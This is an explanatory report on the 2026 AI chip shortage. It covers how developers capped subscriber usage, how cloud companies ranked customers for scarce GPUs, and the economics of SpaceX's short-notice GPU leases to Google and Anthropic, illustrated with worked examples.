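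Limits measured in tokens are hard for customers to check. In November OpenAI told Codex users that it had been undercounting some requests, so they would now reach their limits sooner for the same price. Gupta (2026) complains in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that OpenAI gave no figures. From December, ChatGPT, Work and Codex draw on one allowance, also measured in tokens, though quick chat answers are exempt. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the allowance's size. A developer that doesn't publish the allowance can tighten or loosen it without changing any number that customers see.

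### Why not just raise the price?

When compute was scarce, AI developers left monthly subscription fees mostly unchanged and limited how many tokens subscribers could use. In a simple market, the price would instead rise until demand fell to match supply. The companies that rent out chips did raise their prices. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025, and the price of an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose 48% in two months in spring 2026, from $2.75 to $4.08.

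Flat fees are a large part of the reason developers cap usage instead of raising prices. Subscribers pay nothing extra for one more request, so a higher fee reduces use only by making people leave, and the first to leave are probably those who use the service least. In a hypothetical service with 90 light users who need one unit of computing each and 10 heavy users who need 50 each, a higher fee that drove away a fifth of the light users would free 18 of the 590 units, or 3%. Capping heavy users at 25 units each would free 250 units, or 42%, without affecting the light users.

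This argument doesn't apply to the API, where customers already pay by the token. AI developers could raise that price, as the Chinese company Zhipu did by 83% in early 2026. Zhipu then announced another 8% increase for its latest models. JP Morgan research found that users seemed willing to pay more for valuable work such as coding. Alibaba meanwhile offered free access to one of its Qwen models to attract software developers, who used nearly 1.5 trillion tokens in a day.

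American developers had reason to fear that rivals might do the same, because customers can easily switch to another company's API. Anthropic has offered lower prices to some large customers. Kahn reports that it was trying to move businesses to multi-year contracts with cheaper tokens and a minimum spend. These contracts help Anthropic predict how many chips it will need, though they don't reduce demand today.

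Fairness may matter too. A cap leaves every subscriber with some access, whereas a price high enough to end the shortage gives the tokens to whoever can pay the most. GitHub defended its pause on sign-ups as a way to protect existing paying customers. But caps can also seem unfair when a company reduces what subscribers get for the same fee, as OpenAI found in October.

A single higher price would also be wrong for most of the day. Electricity companies have long had this problem, and economists' answer is peak-load pricing. Suppose a chip costs $48 a day to own and another $0.50 for every hour it works. Customers fill all the chips for six hours a day and leave some idle for the other 18. Spreading the cost of owning a chip evenly over 24 hours gives a price of $2.50 per hour. But an extra off-peak customer can use an idle chip, which adds only $0.50 per hour to costs. An extra peak customer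 requires a new chip, so peak customers should pay the $48. The peak price is then $0.50 + $48/6 = $8.50 per hour, and the off-peak price is $0.50. If the low price attracts enough customers to fill the chips off-peak as well, off-peak customers have to pay part of the $48 too.

Anthropic's peak-hour rule of March was a form of peak-load pricing that used allowance instead of money. A token at 10 a.m. used up more of a subscriber's five-hour allowance than the same token at 10 p.m. Only subscribers close to their limits shifted their usage in response, because the others had allowance to spare. A higher peak price in dollars would have affected all API customers, but many of them can't shift their usage because their products must respond whenever users make requests. A developer also has less reason than an electricity company to sell cheaply at night, since it can use idle chips for training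 and research. Some providers let customers pay more for reserved capacity or priority, so customers decide for themselves whether they can wait.

### A shortage of chips, or a message to investors?

In *Starving Genies*, the software engineer Kent Beck argues that AI developers limit usage to show a path to profit to their investors, who will eventually want evidence of one. He thinks the developers all have this pressure in common, and that other explanations don't fit. Google and Amazon make their own chips and Anthropic has a preferential supply agreement, yet all three cut limits at the same time. Shortages of buildings and power would have hit different companies at different times. Serving users is expensive, but Beck argues that these companies can raise as much money as they need. In April, Axios also wrote that approaching stock market listings made it harder for developers to hide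 how much each new customer added to their computing costs.

The timing is weaker evidence than Beck suggests. Google limited Gemini 3 in November 2025, four months before Anthropic's peak-hour rule and five before GitHub's pause. A simpler explanation for the cluster of restrictions in March and April is that agents spread through all these services in those months. Companies that design their own chips still depend on the same few factories and memory makers as other companies. Customers who leave an overloaded provider also add to the load on the one they switch to.

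Beck's explanation does fit GitHub fairly well. GitHub runs other companies' models for a flat fee, and it wrote in April that a handful of requests often cost more than the user's monthly plan. It began reopening sign-ups 16 days after it started billing by the token. *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (GitHub, 2026) describes new ways to pay for extra use and doesn't attribute the reopening to new capacity. But metering also makes people use less, so a shortage could have led to the same sequence of events.

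Anthropic's accounts fit it less well. Kahn reports that revenue rose 1,300% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving tokens rose 135%. Working backwards from the 2026 figures, that cost fell from about 88% of revenue to about 15%. Investors had reason to worry in 2025, but by the time of the strictest limits Anthropic was earning a lot on each token it sold. Businesses that paid by use brought in about $13.1 billion of the 2026 revenue. The remaining $3.2 billion was more than the whole $2.4 billion cost of serving tokens, so subscribers as a group probably covered their own costs. (The limits themselves helped to keep that cost down, and the heaviest subscribers may well have lost Anthropic money.)

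The peak-hour rule is also hard to explain as a way to save money. Most of a chip's cost is the same whether it works or sits idle, and a token served at 10 a.m. costs about as much as one served at midnight. A company that wanted to spend less would have cut usage at all hours, and wouldn't have offered double usage off-peak.

Customers who paid full price through the API also had trouble getting served. The API had rate limits and frequent outages, and Anthropic raised its limits for Opus on the day it announced the SpaceX deal. If Anthropic had limited subscribers only because they paid too little, it should have been willing to sell as many tokens as possible through the API. A real shortage therefore better explains Anthropic's limits in the spring of 2026.

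One reader replied to Beck that long agent sessions had suffered more than single answers, and took this as a sign of limited infrastructure. But long sessions are also the most expensive to serve, so one would expect the same pattern if the company was trying to save money. Anthropic's behaviour before its stock market filing in October is also inconclusive. Its limits were looser in the months before the filing than in the spring, whereas one would expect them to be strictest in those months if Anthropic was using them to impress investors. But investors also like growth, and looser limits help a company grow.

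OpenAI's reversal in October is better evidence for Beck's side. Complaints could not have given OpenAI more chips, so the smaller allowance it had planned was at least partly a choice about money or about which customers to favour. OpenAI may have taken the extra capacity from another use, or new chips may have arrived in the meantime.

The two motives also reinforce each other. When all the chips are busy, each token a developer serves to a flat-fee subscriber is one it can't sell at the API price. A shortage can explain why a developer needs limits at all, while profit explains why subscribers and OpenClaw users face more of them than businesses do.

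Hourly records of how busy the chips were would be the best evidence of whether the caps were about money or capacity. If chips for serving customers sat idle while subscribers were hitting their caps, the reason was money, and if the chips were fully in use, it was capacity. Developers don't publish such records, but an outsider can check whether a capped customer can buy more tokens immediately at the full price, and whether limits loosen when new chips arrive or when new funding does. Anthropic's changes in May came with new chips, but one case isn't enough to rule out coincidence.

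## How do cloud companies divide scarce chips?

AI developers rent many of their chips from cloud companies, which are short of chips themselves. Google, Microsoft and Amazon must each divide new chips among their own products, their own AI research, AI developers in which they hold shares, large customers with contracts, and everyone else. Outside researchers and evaluators are usually in the last group. In 2026 executives told investors a little about which groups come first. Priority among outside customers also depends on the class of service each one buys.

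### What the companies told investors

In April 2026, an analyst on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, how he decided which projects got capacity when there wasn't enough. Pichai said he starts with what Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, needs to train frontier models, because everything else builds on them. Google then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and its cloud customers. Pichai also said that Google Cloud would have earned more that quarter if it could have met demand.

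Google's CEO was blunter in a podcast interview in October. *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on computing capacity, even though this can limit near-term cloud sales. *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发* (每经网, 2026) adds that Google was moving some capacity from its cloud business to research, and that customers would find it extremely difficult to lock in capacity for 2027. A new data centre takes two to three years from decision to operation, so Google can do little now to add capacity for 2027.

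Google Cloud has grown quickly even though its customers get chips after research does. Its revenue rose 63% to $20 billion in the first quarter and 82% in the second. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that it more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third. Cloud customers still get plenty of chips, but they are the ones who wait when new capacity falls short.

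Google Cloud's backlog, the value of signed contracts it hasn't yet fulfilled, nearly doubled in the first quarter to $462 billion. Quartz attributes the rise to unmet demand, but Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, credited strong sales of AI products to businesses and the inclusion of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, that it will deliver to customers' data centres. The backlog excludes customers Google turned away, because they have no contracts, so it is better evidence of how much future capacity Google has promised than of unmet demand. Ashkenazi expected just over half of the backlog to become revenue within two years. That would average about $29 billion a quarter, nearly one and a half times Google Cloud's first-quarter revenue, before any new customers sign.

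On Microsoft's earnings call in January 2026, the finance chief, Amy Hood, explained how the company splits new GPUs. It first meets growing demand for its own Copilot assistants for office work and coding, then supplies its research and product teams, and gives the remainder to Azure, its cloud division. Hood said Azure's growth rate would have been over 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Azure grew 39%, or 38% without currency changes, so the split lowered its growth by at least one or two percentage points.

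She also suggested that investors treat Microsoft's forecast for Azure as "an allocated capacity guide". Azure's growth rate partly reflects how many chips Microsoft chose to give it, so it is a poor measure of customer demand.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the split by saying that the company wanted the mix of businesses with the highest lifetime value, rather than to maximise just one. Lifetime value is the profit from a customer over the whole relationship. A GPU that Azure rents out brings in money immediately, but the same GPU running Copilot may help keep a company subscribed to Microsoft's office software for years.

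Azure's revenue grew 48% to $33.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). Some of this growth came without new chips. *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers got more work out of existing GPUs, processors and storage, which freed capacity for Foundry, the platform through which Microsoft sells access to AI models. Token prices for high-quality models were also higher than expected. Microsoft's Amy Hood said customers still wanted more than the company could supply. Some capacity that Microsoft had ordered from other companies was also running late.

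Jassy has said more about the size of Amazon's chip shortage than about which customers get capacity first. He wrote on Amazon's website that AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it, and still had unserved demand. Two large customers had asked to buy all the 2026 capacity of Graviton, Amazon's own general-purpose processor. Amazon couldn't agree because that would have left none for other customers.

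In July, Jassy told investors that Amazon wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027. He called existing demand for 2028 "striking", according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. Amazon had just raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, but Fortune (2026) attributes the increase to more expensive memory, so the extra $20 billion will probably buy little extra capacity.

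### Developers with large contracts

A few AI developers take up much of the capacity that cloud companies offer to outsiders. OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or roughly $280 billion, of the $625 billion in contracted future revenue that Microsoft reported in January. In the spring, Amazon announced that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, starting in 2027, and that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts. The two commitments come to nearly twice the power capacity that AWS added in 2025.

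Hood said that Microsoft's contracts with some of its largest customers cover the GPUs' entire useful life, and the company writes off its servers over six years. Another customer can't get those GPUs by offering more money a year later.

Cloud companies also own parts of some of these developers. Microsoft holds shares in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic. A part-owner that supplies such a developer earns the rent and may also gain from a rise in the value of its shares. The gains on shares can be larger than the profit from renting out chips. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported $37.7 billion of income from outside its operations, mostly unrealised gains on shares without a public market price. Google Cloud's operating profit was $6.6 billion. (Such gains can also reverse. Gerut reports an $8.7 billion paper loss on Alphabet's investments in the third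 quarter.)

It's hard to tell whether being part-owned by a cloud company gets a developer more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are also among the largest buyers and sign very long contracts, so they would probably get priority anyway.

### What each class of service promises

Outside customers can buy different degrees of certainty. The names and details vary between suppliers, but most offers fit one of five classes:

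| Class | What the customer gets | What happens when the system is full |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Particular machines, or a fixed rate of tokens, for a set period; the customer pays even if it doesn't use them | The customer keeps its capacity; API requests above the reserved rate fail or join the standard queue |
| Priority | Faster or more reliable API answers at a higher price per token | Its requests go ahead of standard ones; use above an agreed level may drop to standard |
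| On-demand | Machines or tokens at the normal price, with no long commitment | New machines don't start, and API requests fail or slow down; machines already running normally continue |
| Batch | Results by a deadline, often 24 hours, at a discount | The work waits, and may expire if the deadline passes |
| Interruptible | Spare machines, or API service at quiet moments, at a discount | The supplier takes the machines back or refuses the requests |

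Cloud companies can take back interruptible machines, also called spot machines, with very little warning. Amazon has long given customers two minutes to save their work, and Google and Microsoft about 30 seconds. If a program saves its progress once an hour and can't save again in time, each interruption destroys half an hour of work on average. Customers who buy tokens lose only the time it takes to resend a failed request.

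Batch service suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as running a model on thousands of test questions overnight. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced it in 2024 at half their normal token prices. It works poorly for agents because each step depends on the previous step's result. If each step can take up to a day, a 30-step task can take up to a month.

Customers can easily mistake a discount for a reservation. Under Amazon's savings plans, for example, a customer commits to spending a certain amount for one or three years in return for lower prices. The plan doesn't hold any machines for the customer, who needs a separate capacity reservation for that. During a shortage, a company with a three-year commitment could still be unable to start a machine.

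A supplier can sometimes rent out a customer's idle reserved machines as interruptible ones until that customer wants them back. In a shortage, fewer interruptible machines are available, because reserved customers use more of what they hold and suppliers have fewer spare machines of their own. The supply for on-demand customers depends on how much capacity the supplier chooses to leave unreserved.

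### Why sell different degrees of certainty?

Electricity companies have long offered cheaper power to factories that agree to go without it during a shortage. The economists Hung-po Chao and Robert Wilson worked out the theory of such offers in the 1980s and called it priority service. The supplier doesn't know how much each customer would lose from an interruption, and customers have reason to exaggerate if they expect to get more by doing so. If the supplier charges more for more reliable service, customers reveal how much they value reliability by the level of service they buy.

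Suppose a customer gets a benefit of *v* when it receives service. A class with reliability *r* (the chance of being served) and a fee of *p* is then worth *rv* − *p* to that customer. To separate two customers, the supplier has to set the fees of a more reliable class 1 and a less reliable class 2 so that

$$v_{\text{low}} \le \frac{p_1-p_2}{r_1-r_2} \le v_{\text{high}}$$

The fraction is the price of extra reliability. The customer with the higher value finds it worth paying and the other customer doesn't.

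In an invented example, a software company, an online shop and a team that tests AI models each want one machine every day. The supplier has one, two or three machines available, with equal chances. It can therefore promise one customer a machine every day, another a machine on two days out of three, and the last a machine on one day out of three. The daily fees are $45, $20 and $5, and customers pay them whether or not they get a machine. The table shows what each customer would gain per day on average, after paying the fee:

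| Customer | Value of a machine for a day | Always served, $45 | Served 2 days in 3, $20 | Served 1 day in 3, $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | $90 | **$45** | $40 | $25 |
| Online shop | $60 | $15 | **$20** | $15 |
| Testing team | $30 | −$15 | $0 | **$5** |

Each customer does best by choosing a different class, shown in bold. The machines then produce an average of $90 + $40 + $10 = $140 of value per day, before fees. If the supplier instead drew lots every morning, each customer would get a machine two days out of three, and the total would be only $120. With classes, the supplier doesn't have to change its prices every hour or ask customers what their work is worth. It also learns what they would pay for more reliable service, which helps it decide how much capacity to build.

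This assumes that what customers will pay matches the value of their work. Suppose the testing team finds dangerous behaviour in models before criminals do, and a day of its work is worth $150 to society. Most of that benefit goes to people who pay the team nothing, so it still buys the cheapest class of service. The machines then produce $90 + $40 + $50 = $180 of value. A lottery would produce $200, and serving the testing team first, the software company second and the shop last would produce $230. In this example, priority service does worse than a lottery whenever the team's work is worth more than $90 a day to society.

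A small budget has the same effect. The team might know its work is worth $150 a day but have a grant that covers only a $5 fee. The supplier can't distinguish this team from one that doesn't mind waiting, because both buy the same class.

Dividing scarce chips by willingness to pay has an advantage over a lottery, because the amount most customers will pay probably partly reflects how much they need the service. A business that loses sales during an outage, for example, has a reason to pay for reliability. But customers with little money whose work mostly benefits others, such as academic researchers and independent evaluators, will tend to be served last, even if the supplier is neither hostile nor careless.

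### Longer commitments

Suppliers have also made guaranteed access to chips more expensive. Tunguz reports that when CoreWeave raised its prices by 20%, it also extended its minimum contract from one year to three. This comes from an investor's blog, not from CoreWeave, so the terms may not have been the same for every customer.

If a cloud company raises both its hourly price and its minimum contract length, the longer minimum can matter more to customers than the higher price. A hypothetical customer renting 64 GPUs at $2.50 an hour, with a one-year minimum, would have to commit to about $1.4 million. At $3 an hour with a three-year minimum, it would have to commit to about $5 million. The hourly price would rise by 20%, but the minimum commitment would be 3.6 times as large.

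A large AI developer that expects to need more chips every year may not mind signing a three-year contract, but a research group with funding for only one year can't safely do so. The group has to rent on demand, find a supplier with shorter terms, or buy tokens instead of renting chips.

Long contracts protect the supplier against a fall in demand or the arrival of better chips. Hood told investors in October 2025 that Microsoft bought GPUs and other short-lived equipment to match the length of customers' contracts, which reduced the risk of buying too much, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. In the newsvendor rule, such a contract works like a higher resale value, because the supplier gets paid even for chips the customer doesn't use, so the supplier should buy more chips. Longer commitments can shut out small customers at first, but the additional chips can shorten the shortage.

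Reservations can also make a shortage worse in the short term. Alphabet said in April that Google Cloud's customers had outpaced their initial commitments by 45%. A customer that committed to 100 units and now uses 145 has a much weaker claim to the extra 45. If it expects Google to cut those first, it has reason to reserve 145 units next time, or 180 to be safe. When many customers do this, reserved chips may sit idle while others can't get any. Suppliers can rent out some of these idle chips as interruptible machines, but only to customers who can cope with losing them.

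### When the customer is also a rival

All three cloud companies sell capacity to businesses that compete with them. For example, Google limited Meta's use of Gemini in 2026 because it couldn't supply as much as Meta wanted, Quartz reports, citing the Financial Times. Meta competes with Google in developing AI models.

A chip shortage makes it much cheaper for a cloud company to disadvantage a rival. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival would pay the company $3.00 an hour for a chip and use it to take $0.50 of the company's other business. If the company has chips to spare, it would lose $3.00 by refusing the rival and save only $0.50, so it should accept. If all its chips are busy and another customer will pay $2.90, it would lose only $0.10 by refusing and still save the $0.50. The rival also can't easily prove that it was refused for being a rival, because the company really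 is short of chips.

A company can also disadvantage competitors without singling anyone out. Microsoft openly gives GPUs to its own Copilot products before Azure, and some Azure customers make products that compete with Copilot. Google's preference for DeepMind favours Gemini over the models that its cloud customers train. These choices may be good for shareholders, and a company has no general duty to deprive its own products of chips. But the effect on a competing customer is much the same as if the company had meant to hold it back.

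Cloud companies supply direct rivals on a large scale. Microsoft's new contracts in the last quarter of 2025 included a large commitment from Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with GitHub Copilot. Google rents TPUs to Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer. Amazon, which makes its own AI models, has promised OpenAI two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. A cloud company that treated rivals badly would risk losing their business and worrying other customers. If it owns shares in a rival, it also gains from the rival's success.

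These contracts are good evidence that rivals can buy capacity, but weaker evidence about what happens when a rival asks for more than its contract guarantees, which is when the supplier has the most discretion. Customers also have to tell their suppliers how much capacity they'll need and when, which could reveal something about their plans to a supplier with competing products.

Google's limit on Meta fits an ordinary shortage quite well. Quartz reports that other Google customers also got less than they wanted, and that Meta was affected most because its demand was so large. A rule that treated every customer the same, such as a cap on growth, could have had that result, but so could a decision to hold back a competitor. Google declined to comment. Comparing Meta with an equally large Gemini customer that doesn't compete with Google would help distinguish the two explanations, but neither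 Google nor its customers have published the figures needed.

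## What is a bridge lease, and who carries its risk?

A bridge lease is a rental that covers a shortage of computing capacity until the renter's own or long-term capacity is ready. When Google agreed to rent chips from SpaceX in June 2026, it called the deal "a short-term, timely agreement to ensure we have bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its agent platform for businesses. Google already owned more AI computing power than any other company by some estimates, The Next Web notes, and it planned to invest over $180 billion that year. But a new data centre takes two to three years to build, and SpaceX promised the chips in under four months.

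Large cloud contracts often commit customers to renting chips for years, but either side can end SpaceX's leases with Google and Anthropic on 90 days' notice after an initial period. This means SpaceX could take back the chips during a shortage, and the renters could leave when the shortage ends.

### Google's lease

SpaceX disclosed the terms on June 5 in a supplement to its stock market prospectus, which the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) quotes in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and the equipment around them. SpaceX was to add the chips gradually through September, at a reduced fee it didn't disclose. If it missed the September 30 deadline and a one-month grace period, Google could cancel the lease or keep fewer chips at a proportionally lower fee. After December 31, either company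 can end the lease on 90 days' notice.

An average month has 730 hours, so the full fee for one GPU-hour is

$$\frac{\$920{,}000{,}000}{110{,}000 \times 730} \approx \$11.46$$

Google would pay $30.4 billion over the full 33 months, the figure in most headlines. If it gives notice at the first opportunity, it can leave at the end of March 2027 after six payments totaling about $5.5 billion, or 18% of the headline figure. Even those payments depended on SpaceX delivering the chips. SpaceX apparently delivered them, because Google was paying the full fee by late November, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026).

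### Anthropic's lease

Anthropic announced its first lease with SpaceX on May 6. It took over all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built for the chatbot Grok. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the GPUs there include Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer GB200, and that Anthropic planned to use them mostly to serve Claude subscribers.

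Two weeks later SpaceX published the price, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June. Its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), let either party leave on 90 days' notice. The final version of June 12 added that neither could give notice in the first three months. By then the lease covered about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus II, or $5.27 per GPU-hour. Google's rate is more than twice as high, perhaps because its chips are newer on average. SpaceX described Google's chips only as Nvidia GPUs, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the chips rather than rising rents.

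The lease then grew. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's October 26 filing with SpaceX's. Anthropic's filing describes several agreements that the two companies signed and amended between May and October. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, when SpaceX would finish delivering the capacity.

| | Google, June | Anthropic, June | Anthropic, October |
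|---|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $920 million | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if the lease runs its full term | $30.4 billion | $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| First date for notice | after December 31, 2026 | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Earliest exit | end of March 2027 | early November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

Anthropic has two dates in October because it has two main agreements. It didn't say how the $3.1 billion is split between them, but the amount it firmly owes from December onwards must be between about $12 billion (if nearly all the capacity is in the first agreement) and $19 billion (if nearly all is in the second). Either amount is a small part of the $120.5 billion.

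### What the bridge cost Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing on November 2 that it had used $5.0 billion of rented short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion bill for compute and infrastructure (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Anthropic wrote that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Its third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter.

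Anthropic didn't name the supplier. SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or $5.03 billion, and Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. That amount is so close to Anthropic's spending on short-term capacity that SpaceX probably supplied nearly all of it.

Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million primarily on this short-term capacity and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion even at the high rents. It would also have broken even if the short-term capacity had cost 11% less. Anthropic hasn't published the premium it paid over long-term prices, so it's unclear whether those prices would have been low enough for it to break even. But it couldn't get as much long-term capacity as it needed that quarter, so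 the alternative was to turn customers away, and the revenue from those customers paid for at least some of the rent.

Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes ready. But SpaceX can give notice from January, while much of the replacement capacity is years away or uncertain. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion is under contracts that can still be cancelled or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding financing or a building. For example, $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027. Other long-term capacity is due sooner, but if it were late and SpaceX took its chips back in the spring, Anthropic would probably have to tighten its customers'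 limits again.

### Who gains from the right to leave?

An exit right is an option, because its holder may end the lease but doesn't have to. Its value depends on how market rents change. Let *K* be the rent in the lease and *S* the later market rent for the same chips. Compared with renting at the market price, a renter who keeps the lease gains *S* − *K* per hour, which is a loss if *S* is below *K*. If only the renter can leave, it can avoid that loss by ending the lease, so its gain is max(*S* − *K*, 0). If only the owner can leave, the renter's gain is min(*S* − *K*, 0), because the owner ends the lease whenever *S* is above *K*.

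In an invented example, the lease costs $11.50 an hour, and the market rent after the initial period is equally likely to be $15.50 or $7.50. The table gives the renter's gain per GPU-hour. The owner's gain is the same amount with the opposite sign.

| Who can leave | Rents rise to $15.50 | Rents fall to $7.50 | Renter's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +$4 | −$4 | $0 |
| Renter only | +$4 | $0 | +$2 |
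| Owner only | $0 | −$4 | −$2 |
| Either | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A renter who alone can end the lease early should be willing to pay up to $2 an hour more for it. When both sides can end it early, as in SpaceX's leases, the two options cancel out on average. But after the initial period, neither side can hold the other to the old price for more than about three months, whatever the contract's end date. SpaceX therefore loses if rents fall, because it still owns the chips, while Google and Anthropic lose if rents rise, because they still need chips.

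Either company should be able to reopen the price by credibly threatening to leave, as long as leaving isn't too expensive. If switching to a new tenant left the 110,000 GPUs Google rents idle for one month, SpaceX would lose $920 million and would need a 17% higher rent to earn that back over the next six months. Google would have to move its software and find another large cluster. Modest changes in the market therefore probably wouldn't be enough to reopen the price. Google also owns SpaceX shares that The Next Web expected to be worth more than $100 billion after the listing, so it might not want to alarm other shareholders by cancelling.

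In a bad shortage, the renter can't always replace its chips at the market price, although the table assumes it can. Large cloud companies had committed most of their capacity for 2027, and a renter that loses 100,000 GPUs on 90 days' notice may find no comparable cluster at any reasonable price. SpaceX is also most likely to want its chips back during such a shortage. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's" and that SpaceX "might need it back" if "compute gets super tight". A bridge lease of this kind protects the renter well against an ordinary delay in its own data centres, but poorly against a shortage that keeps getting worse.

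Anthropic reduced this risk when it amended its agreements. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice from about August, but it now has to wait until January for one agreement and March for the other. Anthropic gave up its own early exit in return. The change helped Anthropic while rents rose in September and October, then protected SpaceX when they fell in November.

### The owner's side

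SpaceX had chips to rent partly because its own AI business was doing badly. People were reportedly using Grok less. Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* reports that several of xAI's co-founders had left and that Musk said in March that Grok needed to be rebuilt. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI division lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million, and SpaceX invested another $7.7 billion in AI infrastructure. It told investors that the Anthropic lease was a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity".

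That description fits Colossus 1 better than Colossus II. SpaceX moved its own training from Colossus 1 to Colossus II, and Musk had suggested that SpaceX would keep Colossus II for itself. SpaceX then also rented part of Colossus II to Anthropic, while training Grok 5 there. By the autumn, SpaceX was renting to two companies whose models compete with Grok, and one of them supplied a third of SpaceX's revenue.

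SpaceX would probably recover most of its equipment cost even if Google ended the lease as soon as it could. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Google's chips need about a fifth of a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI puts the upfront cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt, and IT之家 gives about $30 billion per gigawatt for SpaceX's planned expansion. Google's share of the equipment would therefore have cost $6 billion to $7.6 billion. Google's six firm payments cover between 73% and 92% of that, and two or three more months would cover the rest, excluding running costs, which are small by comparison. Few landlords recover their costs so fast, and SpaceX can do so because customers will pay so much for chips in a shortage. This explains why it could accept such a short commitment.

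The bigger risk is in the capacity SpaceX builds next. IT之家 reports that SpaceX plans to go from 2.5–3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to about 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027, and to spend $390 billion on the expansion that year. It will have to find tenants for much of that capacity, or use it for its own models, in whatever market exists by then.

In May the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX why it hadn't filed its Anthropic contracts, which a company has to do if its business is "substantially dependent" on them. SpaceX answered that it didn't depend on them, partly because the compute shortage meant the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or to its own models if Anthropic left. That answer was plausible in June, but it would be weaker if the shortage ended, because Anthropic would be most likely to leave when replacements were hard to find.

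### Rents through 2026

Rents are the best public measure of the chip shortage because they respond within days, while limits on customers and new data centres take longer. Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, publishes an index based on actual rental deals. After the spring rise, a Blackwell chip rented for $4.08 an hour. By September 7, Ornn's index put the B200, a common Blackwell chip, at $6.75. If the spring figure is for a comparable chip, rents had risen by about another two thirds.

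Rental prices for older chips rose too. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the rent for an H100, released in 2022, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7. A four-year-old chip would normally get cheaper as better ones arrive. Companies that couldn't get newer chips apparently rented H100s instead, so this increase is stronger evidence of a shortage than a high price for the latest model would be.

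Rents peaked in October and November and then fell. SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, gives Ornn's prices for November 23 and their distance from the peak, from which one can work out the peaks themselves:

| Chip | September 7 | Peak | November 23 | Fall from peak | Change since September 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.56 | about $7.80 (November 11) | $6.53 | 16% | +43% |
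| B200 | $6.75 | about $9.95 (November 8) | $9.07 | 9% | +34% |
| B300 | – | about $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% | – |

The November fall reversed less than half of the autumn's increase for both chips with a September price. It also didn't continue for every chip. In the week to November 28, the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 and the H100 and H200 also rose, while the newer B300 fell to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). (The article doesn't name its index, but the levels are close to Ornn's.) These prices are volatile, so a few weeks of falling rents are weak evidence of a trend. In the summer, the H100 had moved between about $2.50 and over $3 within 30 days.

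Google's rate of $11.46 was far above the index in late August, nearly three months after it signed, when a B200 cost about $6.10. Google was perhaps paying extra for newer chips, a very large connected cluster or quick delivery. By late November, the B300 was only about 5% cheaper than Google's rate. If Google's chips are similar, leaving would save it about $49 million a month out of $920 million, which hardly seems worth the trouble of moving. Google's right to leave is therefore worth very little when it begins, but another price fall like November's would change that.

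### SpaceX's price cut and the returned chips

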